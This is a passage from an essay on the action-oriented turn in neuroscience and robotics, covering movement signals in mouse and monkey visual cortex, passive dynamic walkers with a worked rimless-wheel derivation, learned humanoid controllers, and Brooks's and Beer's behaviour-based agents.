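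Musall and colleagues may have found a case of this in a frontal area that helps to control licking. Average activity there climbed steadily throughout the trial, which a researcher could easily interpret as a decision forming. In the model, the task's contribution to this climb rose during the stimulus and then levelled off. Uninstructed movements contributed more and more during the delay, and licking became the main contributor about a third of a second before the response. Training made the problem worse in one respect, because although the mice fidgeted less as they became experts, they did so at more regular times.

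This is the best evidence in the mouse work that experimenters should record what the body is doing, but it is weaker evidence that they have misunderstood vision. In V1, the visual stimulus and the rest of the task explained most features of the trial average, even though movements explained much of the variation from one trial to the next. Movements could also explain much of the variance without playing a large role in what the animal sees or decides.

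Other recordings, which followed an average of 11,262 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of six mice, suggest how visual signals remain distinguishable from activity related to movement. Sixteen features of the animals' facial movements predicted about 21% of the variance in the main patterns of activity, roughly twice as much as running speed, whisking and pupil size combined. The same neurons responded to pictures and to movements, but the overlap between the two kinds of pattern was almost entirely confined to one dimension, the overall level of activity.

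Two imaginary neurons show why this helps. Suppose a picture changes the activity of neuron A by p and of neuron B by −p, while a movement changes both by m. Then

A = p + m and B = −p + m, so A − B = 2p.

Any later stage of the brain that responds to the difference between the neurons will receive the picture signal whatever the mouse is doing. In the real recordings, a simple classifier using only the picture-specific dimensions identified which of 32 natural images the mouse was looking at, with an error rate of about 10%. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* (2022) is consistent with this. In that study, 47% of the neurons in the visual cortex were active together with a startle-like fidget, but the fidget did not modulate their responses to visual stimuli.

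Movement does not fully explain every apparently cognitive signal. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* (2025) applied the same kind of model to a frontal area of the mouse brain where activity reflects what happened on earlier trials. Posture and movement could not fully account for this history-related activity.

### A map of the whole mouse brain

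These studies covered a few areas at a time, and different laboratories used different tasks. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, set out to remove both limitations. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report recordings that 12 laboratories made from 139 mice, all performing the same task. The researchers inserted thin silicon probes 699 times and reached 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units, many of which combined signals from several neurons. Of these units, 75,708 were well-isolated single neurons.

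The task has a closed loop. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. If it turns the wheel the correct way, it gets water. If not, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait.

For 163 of the 201 regions they analysed, the researchers could work out the wheel's speed from the activity of the region's neurons. In most regions, the activity of more than half of the neurons also varied with at least one movement that the cameras detected, such as a movement of the nose, paws or tongue. The picture on the screen affected far fewer neurons. With the other variables held constant, only 0.5% of all neurons distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. About 4% reflected the direction in which the mouse was about to turn the wheel. They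 did so before any detectable wheel movement, so they were not responding to the feel of the wheel or the motion of the patch.

The contrast between movement and vision is probably smaller than it appears in these numbers. The researchers placed the probes on a grid without first looking for neurons that responded to the part of the screen where the stimulus appeared, so they will have missed many relevant visual neurons. Reward also seemed to affect nearly every region, but some of this activity may reflect licking. Mice lick when they get water, and neural activity during reward had a strong rhythm of about ten cycles per second that closely followed the licking.

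The map is hard to reconcile with the idea that movement involves only a few motor areas. The purpose of the movement signals is less clear. Meshulam and colleagues list several possible sources, including motor planning, efference copies, sensations from the moving limbs and general arousal. They also note that some of the widespread activity before a movement is not needed to perform it. Because the main recordings all came from mice doing the task, the map cannot show how brain activity would have differed in a passive mouse.

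### Monkeys, and what reaches the retina

Much of what neuroscientists know about the visual cortex comes from monkeys, whose vision is far more like human vision than a mouse's is. If body movements affected a monkey's visual cortex as strongly as they affect a mouse's, researchers would have to re-examine decades of experiments in which nobody recorded the monkeys' movements.

Talluri, Kang and colleagues looked for such effects in two macaques (*Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, 2023). They recorded 900 units in V1 and the neighbouring areas V2 and V3/V3A while filming the animals' faces and bodies. The monkeys' heads were fixed, but they could move their arms, legs and trunks, and often did. The researchers adapted the statistical method that Musall and colleagues had used on mice.

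When the monkeys could look wherever they wanted, the results were similar to those from the mice, with movements uniquely explaining more than 0.1% of the variance in 67% of the units. The proportion fell to 5% when the monkeys kept their eyes on a spot in the middle of the screen, although they went on fidgeting.

A movement can affect a visual neuron by two routes. When a monkey shifts in its chair and glances at the door, its V1 neurons may change their firing because a signal about the movement has reached them from elsewhere in the brain, or because the image of the door has reached the eye. A model that includes the glance but not the door will attribute the whole change to the glance. While the monkey fixates, the experimenter knows what is on the retina and can include it in the model. Any remaining effect of movement must come by the other route, and in these monkeys there was almost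 none.

Several checks support this explanation. When the monkeys stopped fixating, the apparent effect of face movements increased, but that of body movements did not. Removing the area around the eyes from the video made this increase smaller. The effect of face movements was also smaller when a monkey's gaze was free but the part of the visual field the neurons respond to fell on blank grey screen. Movement explained even less of the activity on trials with more fidgeting, so its small effect was not simply the result of recording from placid monkeys. In the one monkey where the researchers could compare the two, attention changed the neurons' responses about ten times as much as movement did.

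Talluri and colleagues conclude that the mouse findings give no reason to revisit past research on the primate visual system. That seems fair for the early visual areas, although the evidence comes from only two seated monkeys. The conclusion may not hold beyond those areas. Talluri and colleagues cite work on the macaque prefrontal cortex in which spontaneous movements had effects as large as those of learned movements.

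Sitting and fidgeting might also be too mild a test. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* (Liska, Rowley and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports recordings from two marmosets, small South American monkeys, that were rewarded for running on a wheel. The researchers showed them drifting stripes and compared the results with existing mouse recordings made with similar stimuli, using the same analysis for both. V1 neurons in mice responded on average 1.52 times as strongly to their preferred stripes when the mice ran as when the mice stood still. In the marmosets the ratio was 0.90, a slight decrease. Across all the stripes, the ratios were 1.40 in mice and 1.01 in marmosets.

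The one exception was a group of 147 units in one marmoset that responded to the edges of the visual field. These units fired about 13% more during running, a much smaller increase than in mice. Primates see fine detail only at the centre of gaze, and mice have no comparable specialisation, so the edges of a monkey's vision may be the better counterpart of mouse vision.

Liska and colleagues also checked what reached the retina. The marmosets made slightly larger and more frequent eye movements while running, but these should have raised the neurons' firing by less than 1%, so they cannot explain a decrease. The researchers could not do the same check on the mice, because many of the mouse recordings lacked good enough video of the eyes. Some of the effect in mice may therefore be visual. Not all of it can be, because most of the recordings of some 11,000 neurons took place in darkness and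 showed the same link between movement and activity as those with a grey screen. Talluri and colleagues also point out that areas that prepare movements send substantial direct connections to V1 in mice but not in monkeys.

The monkey results are a serious setback for anyone who took the running mouse as a model of vision in general. But an enactivist can object to how Talluri and colleagues set up the problem. They had the monkeys stop looking around, which monkeys rarely do for long, to remove the effect of movement on the view and, through the view, on the brain. That effect is the brain-body-environment coupling that the action-oriented turn is about.

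This objection works only if looking around does more than deliver a series of images. Otherwise, an experimenter could learn just as much by showing the same images to a passive animal. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) compared neural responses when monkeys explored natural scenes with their own eye movements and when the scenes were flashed in front of them. During exploration, more V1 neurons responded, and they responded sooner and with more uniform delays. Differences in contrast did not explain this, and the study attributes it to predictions from higher brain areas. But suddenly showing a scene is not much like a glance, which replaces one part of a continuous scene with another. A fairer comparison would move the scene across a still eye exactly as the animal's own eye movements had done.

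Li, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, went further and let the animals move freely, recording from V1 while each marmoset wore a head-mounted eye tracker. The timing of natural gaze shifts organised the neurons' activity, but most of this pattern disappeared when the animals had no visual input. Movement therefore affects primate V1 mainly by changing what the animal sees. This supports studying early vision in animals that look around for themselves, but gives much less support to the idea that signals from the rest of the body continually reshape V1 activity.

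### People outside the scanner

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a human brain, so in human studies the criticism that subjects are passive is largely about scanners. In fMRI, a person lies in a narrow tube, and a head movement of a few millimetres can spoil the data. The person can press buttons and move their eyes but cannot walk, turn round or pick up a cup. Conventional MEG tracks faster changes in brain activity but is almost as restrictive. Its sensors work only at very low temperatures, so they sit in a large, rigid helmet filled with liquid helium, and the person must keep their head still inside it.

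In 2018 Elena Boto and colleagues described a wearable MEG system. It uses optically pumped magnetometers, small sensors that measure a magnetic field by its effect on a gas of atoms and need no extreme cooling. A cast fitted to the person's head holds the sensors against the scalp, so they move with the head. A sensor that moves through the Earth's magnetic field registers changes far larger than those the brain produces, so Boto and colleagues placed the person in a shielded room, between coils that cancelled most of the remaining field. Their volunteers could nod, stretch, drink and play a simple ball game during the recording, and the results compared well with those of conventional MEG.

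This responded to the forum's request for new technology, but it only demonstrated a method. The volunteers stayed within the small region where the coils worked. If anything, the agreement with conventional MEG is mildly reassuring about the older recordings.

In a 2021 study, Matthias Stangl and colleagues recorded from five people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory and navigation. The electrodes belonged to an implanted device that treats seizures and can also record brain activity, so the patients could walk around a room during recording. Slow rhythms in this region were stronger when a patient was near a wall than in the middle of the room. This difference was greater when the patient's location mattered for the task.

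The patients also sat on a chair and watched someone else walk around the same room. The rhythms varied with that person's distance from the walls, much as they had with the patients' own. Action-oriented researchers can take this as support for their view of social life, since the brain seems to use one mechanism for a person's own movements and other people's. But a similar signal also appears in someone who is sitting still, so the study does not show that a seated observer's brain lacks something a walker's brain has. The experience of walking around the room may have made the signal in seated patients possible, and with five patients it is hard to say how general the result is.

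Most of the human evidence that self-produced input matters comes from simpler studies, such as those of the frozen virtual corridor and of people hearing their own voices. These studies were informative because they compared the same input with and without the subject's control over it; walking without that comparison would not have been enough.

### In defence of controlled experiments

Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon had defended the traditional approach in 2005, in *In praise of artifice*. Their opponents were fellow vision scientists rather than enactivists, and wanted to replace stripes and dots with photographs and films of natural scenes. Rust and Movshon agreed that a theory of vision must eventually predict how the brain responds to natural scenes, but denied that such scenes are a good place to start. In a photograph, brightness, contrast, edges and textures vary together in complicated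 ways, so if a neuron fires, the experimenter has little chance of telling which of them caused it. With an artificial stimulus, the experimenter can change one property and leave the rest alone. Rust and Movshon thought natural scenes should come in later, to test models that researchers have built from simpler stimuli.

The argument applies even more strongly to natural behaviour, because an animal that walks around freely changes its view, posture, arousal and breathing all at once. In the macaque experiment, the apparent influence of movement on two thirds of the units nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for what was on the retina, which they knew because the monkeys were looking at a dot. The strongest findings in favour of the turn also came from highly artificial situations. Researchers needed a clamp, a ball and a screen to discover the doubling in running mice.

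But Rust and Movshon's argument is about stimuli, and an artificial stimulus does not require a passive subject. A mouse that turns a wheel to move a striped patch controls a very simple stimulus in a closed loop, while a person watching a film in a scanner has no control over a rich, natural stimulus.

Experiments with films have nevertheless revealed a good deal about how people process complex events. In 2004 Uri Hasson and colleagues showed five people half an hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* during fMRI and asked them only to watch. Activity rose and fell together across viewers in nearly a third of the cortical surface. The researchers could identify what an area responded to by finding the moments when it was most active, without deciding in advance what to test. One region was most active during close-ups of faces. The viewers could move their eyes, but this was otherwise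 an open-loop experiment of the kind that Dominey and colleagues criticise.

Computer games come closer to what proponents of the action-oriented turn want, because the player's actions determine what appears next. In 2006 Hugo Spiers and Eleanor Maguire scanned London taxi drivers while they played a commercial video game that simulated the city in detail, driving to destinations their passengers requested. The hippocampus, which is essential for remembering places, was more active when the drivers first planned a route than when they were following it. The drivers lay on their backs throughout and steered with a hand-held controller.

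A game in a scanner therefore lets players' actions change what they see, but it involves little of the body. When a real taxi turns a corner, the balance organs in the driver's inner ears detect the rotation, and the driver's head and neck move. Rotating a mouse in this way produces signals even in V1, where neurons also respond to head movements. A brain can't receive such signals in the normal way in a scanner or when the head is clamped, as it was for most of the mice and monkeys in these experiments.

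## Machines that walk downhill without a brain

Recordings from running mice and fidgeting monkeys show how movement affects the brain, but not how much of a movement the brain has to produce. Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer by training, approached that question by building a walking machine without a controller.

In *Passive Dynamic Walking*, McGeer (1990) ranked the two-legged robots of the 1980s by how much they relied on active control. In one of them, feedback control generated the whole motion. McGeer placed a machine whose gait comes from gravity and inertia alone at the opposite extreme. He took the inspiration from a toy that waddles down a shallow slope, rocking sideways to free its feet, and the strategy from the Wright brothers, who learned to build gliders before they added an engine.

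McGeer's test machine had stiff legs about half a metre long. To keep it from toppling sideways, he gave it two outer legs that swung together and alternated with a single middle leg, the way a person moves on crutches. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait. On a slope of 2.5% it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

McGeer's stiff-legged walker had small motors, though they did not push it along. A stiff leg scrapes the ground as it swings past the other, so the motors pulled up the swinging foot just far enough to clear the ground, as McGeer's earlier report, also called *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1988), explains. They wasted about 3 joules per step, some fifteen times what the walking itself dissipated. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe the passive walker as having no sensors, motors or electronics, which is true of the toy and of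 later machines with knees, but not quite of this one.

### Why the pace settles down

The machine walks at a particular speed and returns to it after a small disturbance. McGeer explained this using a wagon wheel with no rim, and Tedrake (2024) works through the simplest version in his MIT lecture notes, *Underactuated Robotics*. All the mass *m* sits at the hub. The spokes are weightless and have length *l*, with an angle of 2α between neighbours, and the ground slopes down at an angle γ. Each spoke serves as a leg for one step.

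Let θ be the angle of the supporting spoke from the vertical, positive when it leans downhill. When two spokes touch the ground together, they are symmetric about a line perpendicular to the slope, which leans downhill by γ. A step therefore starts at θ = γ − α and ends at θ = γ + α.

During the step the hub swings over the foot like an upside-down pendulum and loses no energy. Its height above the foot is *l* cos θ, so over the whole step it drops by

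*l*[cos(γ − α) − cos(γ + α)] = 2*l* sin α sin γ.

If ω is the angular speed at the start of the step and ω′ the speed just before the next spoke lands, conservation of energy gives

½*ml*²ω′² = ½*ml*²ω² + 2*mgl* sin α sin γ, so ω′² = ω² + 4(*g*/*l*) sin α sin γ.

Then the next spoke hits the ground, and the model assumes that it neither bounces nor slips. Just before the impact, the hub is moving at right angles to the old spoke. Just after, it can move only at right angles to the new one, which stands at 2α to the old. The impact destroys the part of the hub's velocity that points along the new spoke, and the fraction cos 2α survives. Combining the two stages gives the rule for a whole step:

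ω²(next) = cos²(2α) × [ω² + 4(*g*/*l*) sin α sin γ].

At the steady speed ω\*, the two sides are equal with ω = ω\*, which gives

ω\* = cot(2α) × √[4(*g*/*l*) sin α sin γ].

Subtracting the steady case from the general rule shows what happens to a disturbance:

ω²(next) − ω\*² = cos²(2α) × (ω² − ω\*²).

For a wheel with spokes one metre long and α = 0.3 radians, on a slope of 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees), the descent adds 0.695 to ω² at every step, and each impact then multiplies ω² by cos²(0.6), or 0.681. The steady speed is 1.22 radians per second, and any difference from the steady value of ω² shrinks by about a third per step. A wheel launched too fast, at 1.5 radians per second, slows to 1.42, 1.36 and 1.31 over the next three steps. One launched at 0.8 speeds up to 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10. After ten steps, about 2% of the original difference in ω² remains.

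The rule holds only if the wheel gets over the top of each step. The spoke starts out leaning 0.24 radians uphill, and to carry the hub past the vertical it needs

ω² > 2(*g*/*l*)[1 − cos(α − γ)] = 0.562,

or a speed above 0.75 radians per second. The steady speed clears this easily. A wheel launched at 0.7 doesn't, and it rocks back and comes to rest on two spokes. On slopes gentler than about 0.029 radians the steady speed itself would be too low, and the wheel always stops.

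The wheel corrects its speed without measuring it. The slope supplies the same amount of energy at each step, while the impact removes a fixed fraction of whatever energy the wheel has, so a fast wheel loses more than it gains and a slow one gains more than it loses. Roboticists call this self-stabilisation. The impacts that correct the speed also waste energy. McGeer calculated that as a two-legged walker's feet grow from points into large sections of a wheel, the slope it needs falls to zero. But the share of a speed error that remains after each step rises from 20% to 100%, which means the most efficient design doesn't correct its speed at all.

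### From the wheel to a pair of legs

Unlike a wheel, which always has a spoke ready for the next step, a walker has to swing a leg forward in time, and this adds two more ways to go wrong. McGeer calculated that in the test machine, 70% of a small error in speed would survive each step, much as in the wheel. An error in the swing of the free leg would vanish almost at once. The most persistent error was a mismatch between speed and step length, which McGeer called the totter mode. The machine would over-correct, alternating between steps that were too long and too short, and 83% of the error would survive each step.

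These figures apply only to small errors. McGeer found that many passive walkers fall over if the speed of the supporting leg is more than a few percent wrong at launch, although the swinging leg can start at almost any speed. A typical walker could survive a shove about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple the same machine standing still with its legs locked. A little friction in the hip could eliminate the gait, as could shifting the legs' centre of mass slightly forwards or backwards. McGeer could feel the effect of a shift of a few millimetres when launching the machine. Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005), in *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, mapped the starting conditions from which the simplest two-legged model recovers and likewise found that it is stable but tolerates only very small disturbances.

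The machine's steps were slower than McGeer's equations predicted, and the two agreed only after he added rolling friction at the rubber soles, in an amount chosen to fit. The test on the ramp included physics that the equations had left out, which is a small example of why Hoffmann and Pfeifer prefer robots to simulations.

It is less clear whether people walk like this. Tedrake's notes cite an earlier observation that the muscles of a swinging human leg are nearly inactive except at the start and end of the swing, which suggests that the leg mostly falls forward by itself. But McGeer stood on a ledge, let one leg dangle and measured a natural swing period of about 1.4 seconds. McGeer's walking steps took only 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, or 36–39% of that period, whereas an idealised passive leg would take 65%. So McGeer, at least, drove the leg forward faster than gravity alone would.

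### Replacing the slope with small motors

A useful theory of human walking must explain walking on level ground as well as downhill. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) therefore describes three robots based on passive designs, with just enough power added to walk on the flat. The Cornell robot pushes off with its ankles, using springs that a small motor winds up between steps. Its hip has no motor, and its knees have only latches. Its controller is 68 lines of code that switch components on and off when a foot touches down. A robot built at Delft swings its legs with air-driven artificial muscles at the hip and needs about 30 lines of code. The third, from MIT, has motors in its ankles and learns how to use them.

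Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport, a unitless number equal to the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. For a machine powered only by gravity, it roughly equals the slope, which was about 0.025 for McGeer's biped. For the powered machines, Collins and colleagues distinguish the total energy a walker consumes from the mechanical work its motors or muscles do.

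| Walker | Total energy | Mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell biped | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft biped | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT biped | 10.5 | at least 0.02 |
| Honda Asimo | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Asimo, the best-known humanoid of the time, controlled the angle of every joint at every moment. It used an estimated sixteen times as much energy as a person to move the same weight the same distance, while the Cornell robot used about as much as a person. The estimate for Asimo is based on its published battery life and speed, and on a guess that half the energy reached the joints, but the gap is too large for errors in the estimate to matter much.

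People who cite this result tend to leave out the Delft and MIT rows. Both robots used *more* total energy than Asimo, for reasons that have little to do with walking. The Delft robot lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carried a power-hungry computer on a very light body. Their low mechanical work still supports the principle, but only one of the three robots, the one designed for economy, matched a person's total consumption.

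The Cornell robot was not robust either. At its best, it walked successfully on about 30% of attempts. It fell on uneven ground, and about one part broke per day of testing. Its builders tried various foot shapes, and only one worked. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, conceded that Asimo, by contrast, could walk uphill and climb stairs, but they expected engineers to gradually widen the range of the passive designs. Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, still judged such robots efficient but limited in stability, robustness and versatility.

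The MIT robot is more relevant to brains because it learned to walk. It could already walk down a ramp with its motors holding the ankles still. As the robot walked on level ground, its learning program made small random changes to 35 parameters and kept those that brought its gait closer to the one on the ramp. It typically learned to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, with no practice in simulation. Collins and colleagues credit the body, since a machine that can nearly walk already has little left to learn. That is plausible, but nobody tested the same program on a badly designed body to see how much longer learning would take.

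### Is it cognition, and is it computation?

A defender of the representation-centred view can accept all this without giving up the view. No one claimed that a wheel needs an internal model to roll down a hill, and a passive walker has no goals, perceives nothing and can't choose to stop. Hoffmann and Pfeifer would agree with much of that, since they present the walker as a case of coordinated behaviour with no cognition behind it.

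Someone who saw only a film of the walker's legs could write a program that commands each joint through the same sequence of angles. The program would reproduce the gait very well, but it would be wrong as an explanation, because the walker contains no such commands. Similarly, a modeller who studies a nerve circuit for walking without attaching it to legs risks crediting the circuit with work that the legs do. This is a good argument for including the body in models of how the brain controls locomotion. It is a much weaker argument for including the body in models of abilities such as arithmetic, because nobody has shown that the passive movement of limbs contributes to them.

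Some advocates of the action-oriented view go further and claim that the walker's body performs "morphological computation", meaning work that the brain would otherwise have to do. Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, disagree. By their preferred definition, a physical system computes only if someone can encode a problem in its starting state, let it run, and read the answer from its final state. A slide rule meets this definition, but the walker is only "pure physics walking" because its steps don't give the answer to a problem.

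They also doubt that the brain had any computation to offload to the body. A gecko can climb glass because the fine hairs on its feet make extremely close contact with the surface. Without those feet it would fall, however large its brain was. Calling the body's contribution computation also weakens the case for embodiment, because if legs computed, a conventional computer could in principle do their part of the job, which advocates of embodiment want to deny.

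Müller and Hoffmann accept a few cases as real computation. In simulations, a network of springs and masses can reproduce the behaviour of abstract mathematical oscillators if a simple trained readout combines the movements of its parts. But they class the walker differently, as a body that makes control easier.

*Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) defends the term "morphological computation" because McGeer's machine was built to simulate something present in human walking. It defines the term as whatever the body and environment, rather than the controller, contribute to behaviour. The walker fits this definition, but so does the gecko's foot, and "computation" then means no more than "contribution". In *The body is not there to compute*, Hoffmann (2025) recalls a colleague's suggestion that "morphological non-computation" would be a better name.

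Hoffmann also doubts that information theory will help anyone design a body, and proposes the passive walker as a test. *Softness is something you also need! Why compliance helps control* (2026) comes close to such a test, using a passive walker with a springy ankle. Its results suggest that a body changes which states a walker can be in without falling and how often it visits each one, and therefore how much information a controller would have to handle. Researchers can measure this effect without deciding whether an ankle computes.

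### Humanoids that learn in simulation

Engineers have since mostly moved away from this approach. The humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026 have a motor at nearly every joint, and their controllers are neural networks that learn to walk by trial and error in simulation. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) describes a typical example, in which a single workstation runs 2,048 simulated copies of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The copies practise on boxes, beams, wedges and stakes, and the terrain gets harder as they improve. The trained controller then runs on a real robot.

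These robots can cross terrain that no passive walker could. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a physical G1 humanoid succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams without further training. The humanoid in *SSR* (2026) walked 1.3 kilometres over varied ground through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep. The method also worked on a larger humanoid of a different make.

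So a robot can walk well without a body that can almost walk by itself, because enough control and training make up for limbs that were not tuned to swing in time. The G1 that crossed the stepping stones also had a forward model of its own state and its view of the ground. Tests with parts of the controller removed indicated that this model helped, which is awkward for radical enactivists.

The body's contribution to walking shows in how much energy a robot uses. *ECO* (2026), a study of energy-saving humanoid walking, notes that it is still hard to make more complex legged robots as efficient as passive walkers. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) adapted McGeer's slope for training. Early in training, they applied forces equivalent to a downhill slope to a simulated G1, which made efficient gaits easier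 to find, and they later removed those forces. In simulation this cut the mechanical cost of transport by 7–15%, depending on speed. On the real robot the saving was 16% when the controller also had examples of walking motion to learn from. Without them it was 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials. These savings are useful but far smaller than the difference between Asimo and the Cornell biped.

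The learned controllers can reasonably be called embodied. Hoffmann, a critic of brains without bodies, recommends this kind of trial-and-error learning, in simulation if necessary, because it lets a robot discover what its body can do for it. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) criticize a different kind of robot, one run by a large language or vision model and trained on recordings of a human operator. They compare it to the kitten in the gondola, though they grant that the recordings may at least include the motor commands. In the same comparison, a simulated G1 corresponds to the kitten that walks, because it learns from its own movements.

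The controller learns in a closed loop, but the body and the floor are simulated, which weakens the case for insisting on a physical robot. If a controller can learn in a simulated body and then cross real stepping stones, the simulation must have captured most, though not all, of the physics that matters for walking. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two controllers for a four-legged robot, one of which had learned to save energy. In simulation, the controller without that training handled harder terrain. On the real robot, it used about twice as much energy as the other on flat ground and failed all five attempts at a course of raised platforms and a ramp. Sensitivity to delay may be part of the reason. Adding a 20-millisecond delay to the simulated controls nearly tripled its errors in speed, but increased those of the energy-saving controller by only about a third.

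## A simulated agent that tells circles from diamonds, and whether it needs internal models

A passive walker cannot go around an obstacle because it cannot sense one. In the second half of the 1980s, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built robots that could, with as little as possible between the sensors and the motors. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) describes layers that each produce a whole activity, rather than separate units for sensing, thinking and acting. The layers run in parallel, and each senses the world and acts on it directly.

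The lowest layer of Allen, Brooks's first robot of this kind, avoided collisions. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, added up the pushes, and drove the robot in the resulting direction. The next layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so. Following that heading alone would have driven Allen into walls, so the layer combined it with the pushes from below and sent the result to the motors in place of the lower layer's command. A third layer picked out distant places and steered towards them, overriding the wandering. Brooks called the scheme the subsumption architecture because a new layer uses the ones beneath it and sometimes overrules them, but never replaces them. If the top layer fails, the robot still wanders, and if the wandering layer fails too, it still moves out of people's way.

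A later robot from the same laboratory, Herbert, roamed office corridors and collected empty drink cans. According to the website A History of AI, its modules sent each other no messages. The arm began to reach for a can when the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers.

Brooks, as quoted by Hoffmann and Pfeifer, concluded that it is better "to use the world as its own model". A stored map is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, and the robot then has to detect the error and repair the map. A robot that keeps looking instead has no map to repair, but it must be able to sense whatever it needs when it needs it.

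The title of Brooks's paper is more sweeping than his position. His modules could have internal states, though he argued against calling them representations. A later historical study with almost the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." He rejected explicit representations of goals and the classical central model that tracks objects one by one. Maja Matarić, a student in his group, soon built a layered robot called Toto that remembered landmarks and could find its way back to them.

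### The mathematics of coupling

Brooks argued mainly by building things. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, put the underlying idea into equations. Randall Beer treats the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, meaning systems whose present state determines how they will change next:

dA/dt = F(A, S(E))

dE/dt = G(E, M(A))

Here A is the state of the agent, such as the activity of its neurons, and E is the state of the environment, including the agent's position. S(E) is what the agent senses of the environment, and M(A) is the effect of its motor activity on the environment. Both S and M depend on the agent's body. In an open-loop experiment, the researcher replaces S(E) with a signal they choose, so the second equation is no longer needed.

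A made-up example shows what the researcher then misses. Let the agent be a single neuron with activity A, let E be how far a light lies to one side, and let

dA/dt = −A + 2E and dE/dt = −E + bA,

where b is the effect of the agent's movement on the position of the light. If the experimenter fixes the light at E = 1, A moves smoothly to 2 and stays there. If the agent is switched off, so that A = 0, E shrinks smoothly to zero. Neither part can do anything more interesting alone, because a system of this kind with only one variable cannot oscillate.

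Once the two are coupled, their states change over time in proportion to e^(λt), with λ = −1 ± √(2b). If b = −2, the movement brings the light nearer the middle. Then λ = −1 ± 2i, and the agent and the light swing back and forth as they settle. If b = 2, the movement pushes the light further out. One value of λ is then +1, and both quantities grow without limit. The agent's own equation is the same in both cases, so an experimenter who measured it perfectly in the open loop still could not tell from it alone whether the coupled system would settle.

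Researchers have also evolved a larger simulated network that both categorises objects and balances a pole. They similarly found that indistinguishable stretches of its neural activity could accompany quite different behaviour.

Anyone who has both equations can calculate the behaviour of the pair, as in the example. The equations don't favour either side in the dispute over representations, since F may contain a complete internal map, and a classical sense-think-act robot obeys the same pair of equations. Beer later acknowledged in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. To find out whether an agent has internal models, researchers have to examine its internal workings.

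### An agent with fourteen neurons

Beer therefore evolved agents simple enough to analyse in full, with behaviour that looks at least slightly cognitive. In the version he published in 2003, an object falls from the top of a two-dimensional world while the agent slides left and right along the bottom. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out the sixteen equations that define the whole system, of which fourteen describe neurons. Seven sensory neurons each receive a signal from one of seven rays that fan upwards from the body, and the nearer the object that a ray meets, the stronger the signal. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also connect to one another, and these drive two motor neurons. Each neuron obeys an equation of the form

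τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The state sᵢ of a neuron decays towards zero unless other neurons or a sensor sustain it. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ and gⱼ set how easily and how steeply neuron j responds, and Iᵢ is the input from a ray, if any. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron's state changes. In the other two equations, the object falls at 3 units of distance per unit of time, and the agent moves sideways at 5 times the difference between the outputs of the motor neurons, so its speed never exceeds 5.

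Beer evolved the agent's network instead of writing a rule for telling the shapes apart. An evolutionary program scored networks on how well they caught circles and avoided diamonds, copied the better ones with small random changes to their parameters, and repeated this over many generations. Beer was surprised to find that the successful agent moves from side to side beneath the falling object several times before settling under it or off to one side.

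To explain this scanning, Beer separated the loop into the effect of the object's relative position on the agent's motion and the effect of that motion on the relative position. For the first effect, he held the object at each possible position and calculated the sideways velocity at which the network would eventually settle. The resulting map showed where the agent would head towards the object and where it would head away.

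Beer then drew the agent's actual paths on the map. In a real trial the network does not have time to settle, because the agent's position keeps changing. If the agent is moving towards the object when it enters a region that favours moving away, it turns round only if it stays there long enough for its neurons to respond. Otherwise it overshoots into the next region. The agent scans through a series of these reversals and overshoots, ending up under a circle or to one side of a diamond. If the object fell faster, the same network would overshoot in different places, so the wiring alone does not explain where the agent ends up.

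Beer also calculated a map for each interneuron. The maps for four of them roughly add up to the agent's map for circles, and the fifth contributes little. In *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble stress that nothing in the network works as a circle detector or a diamond detector.

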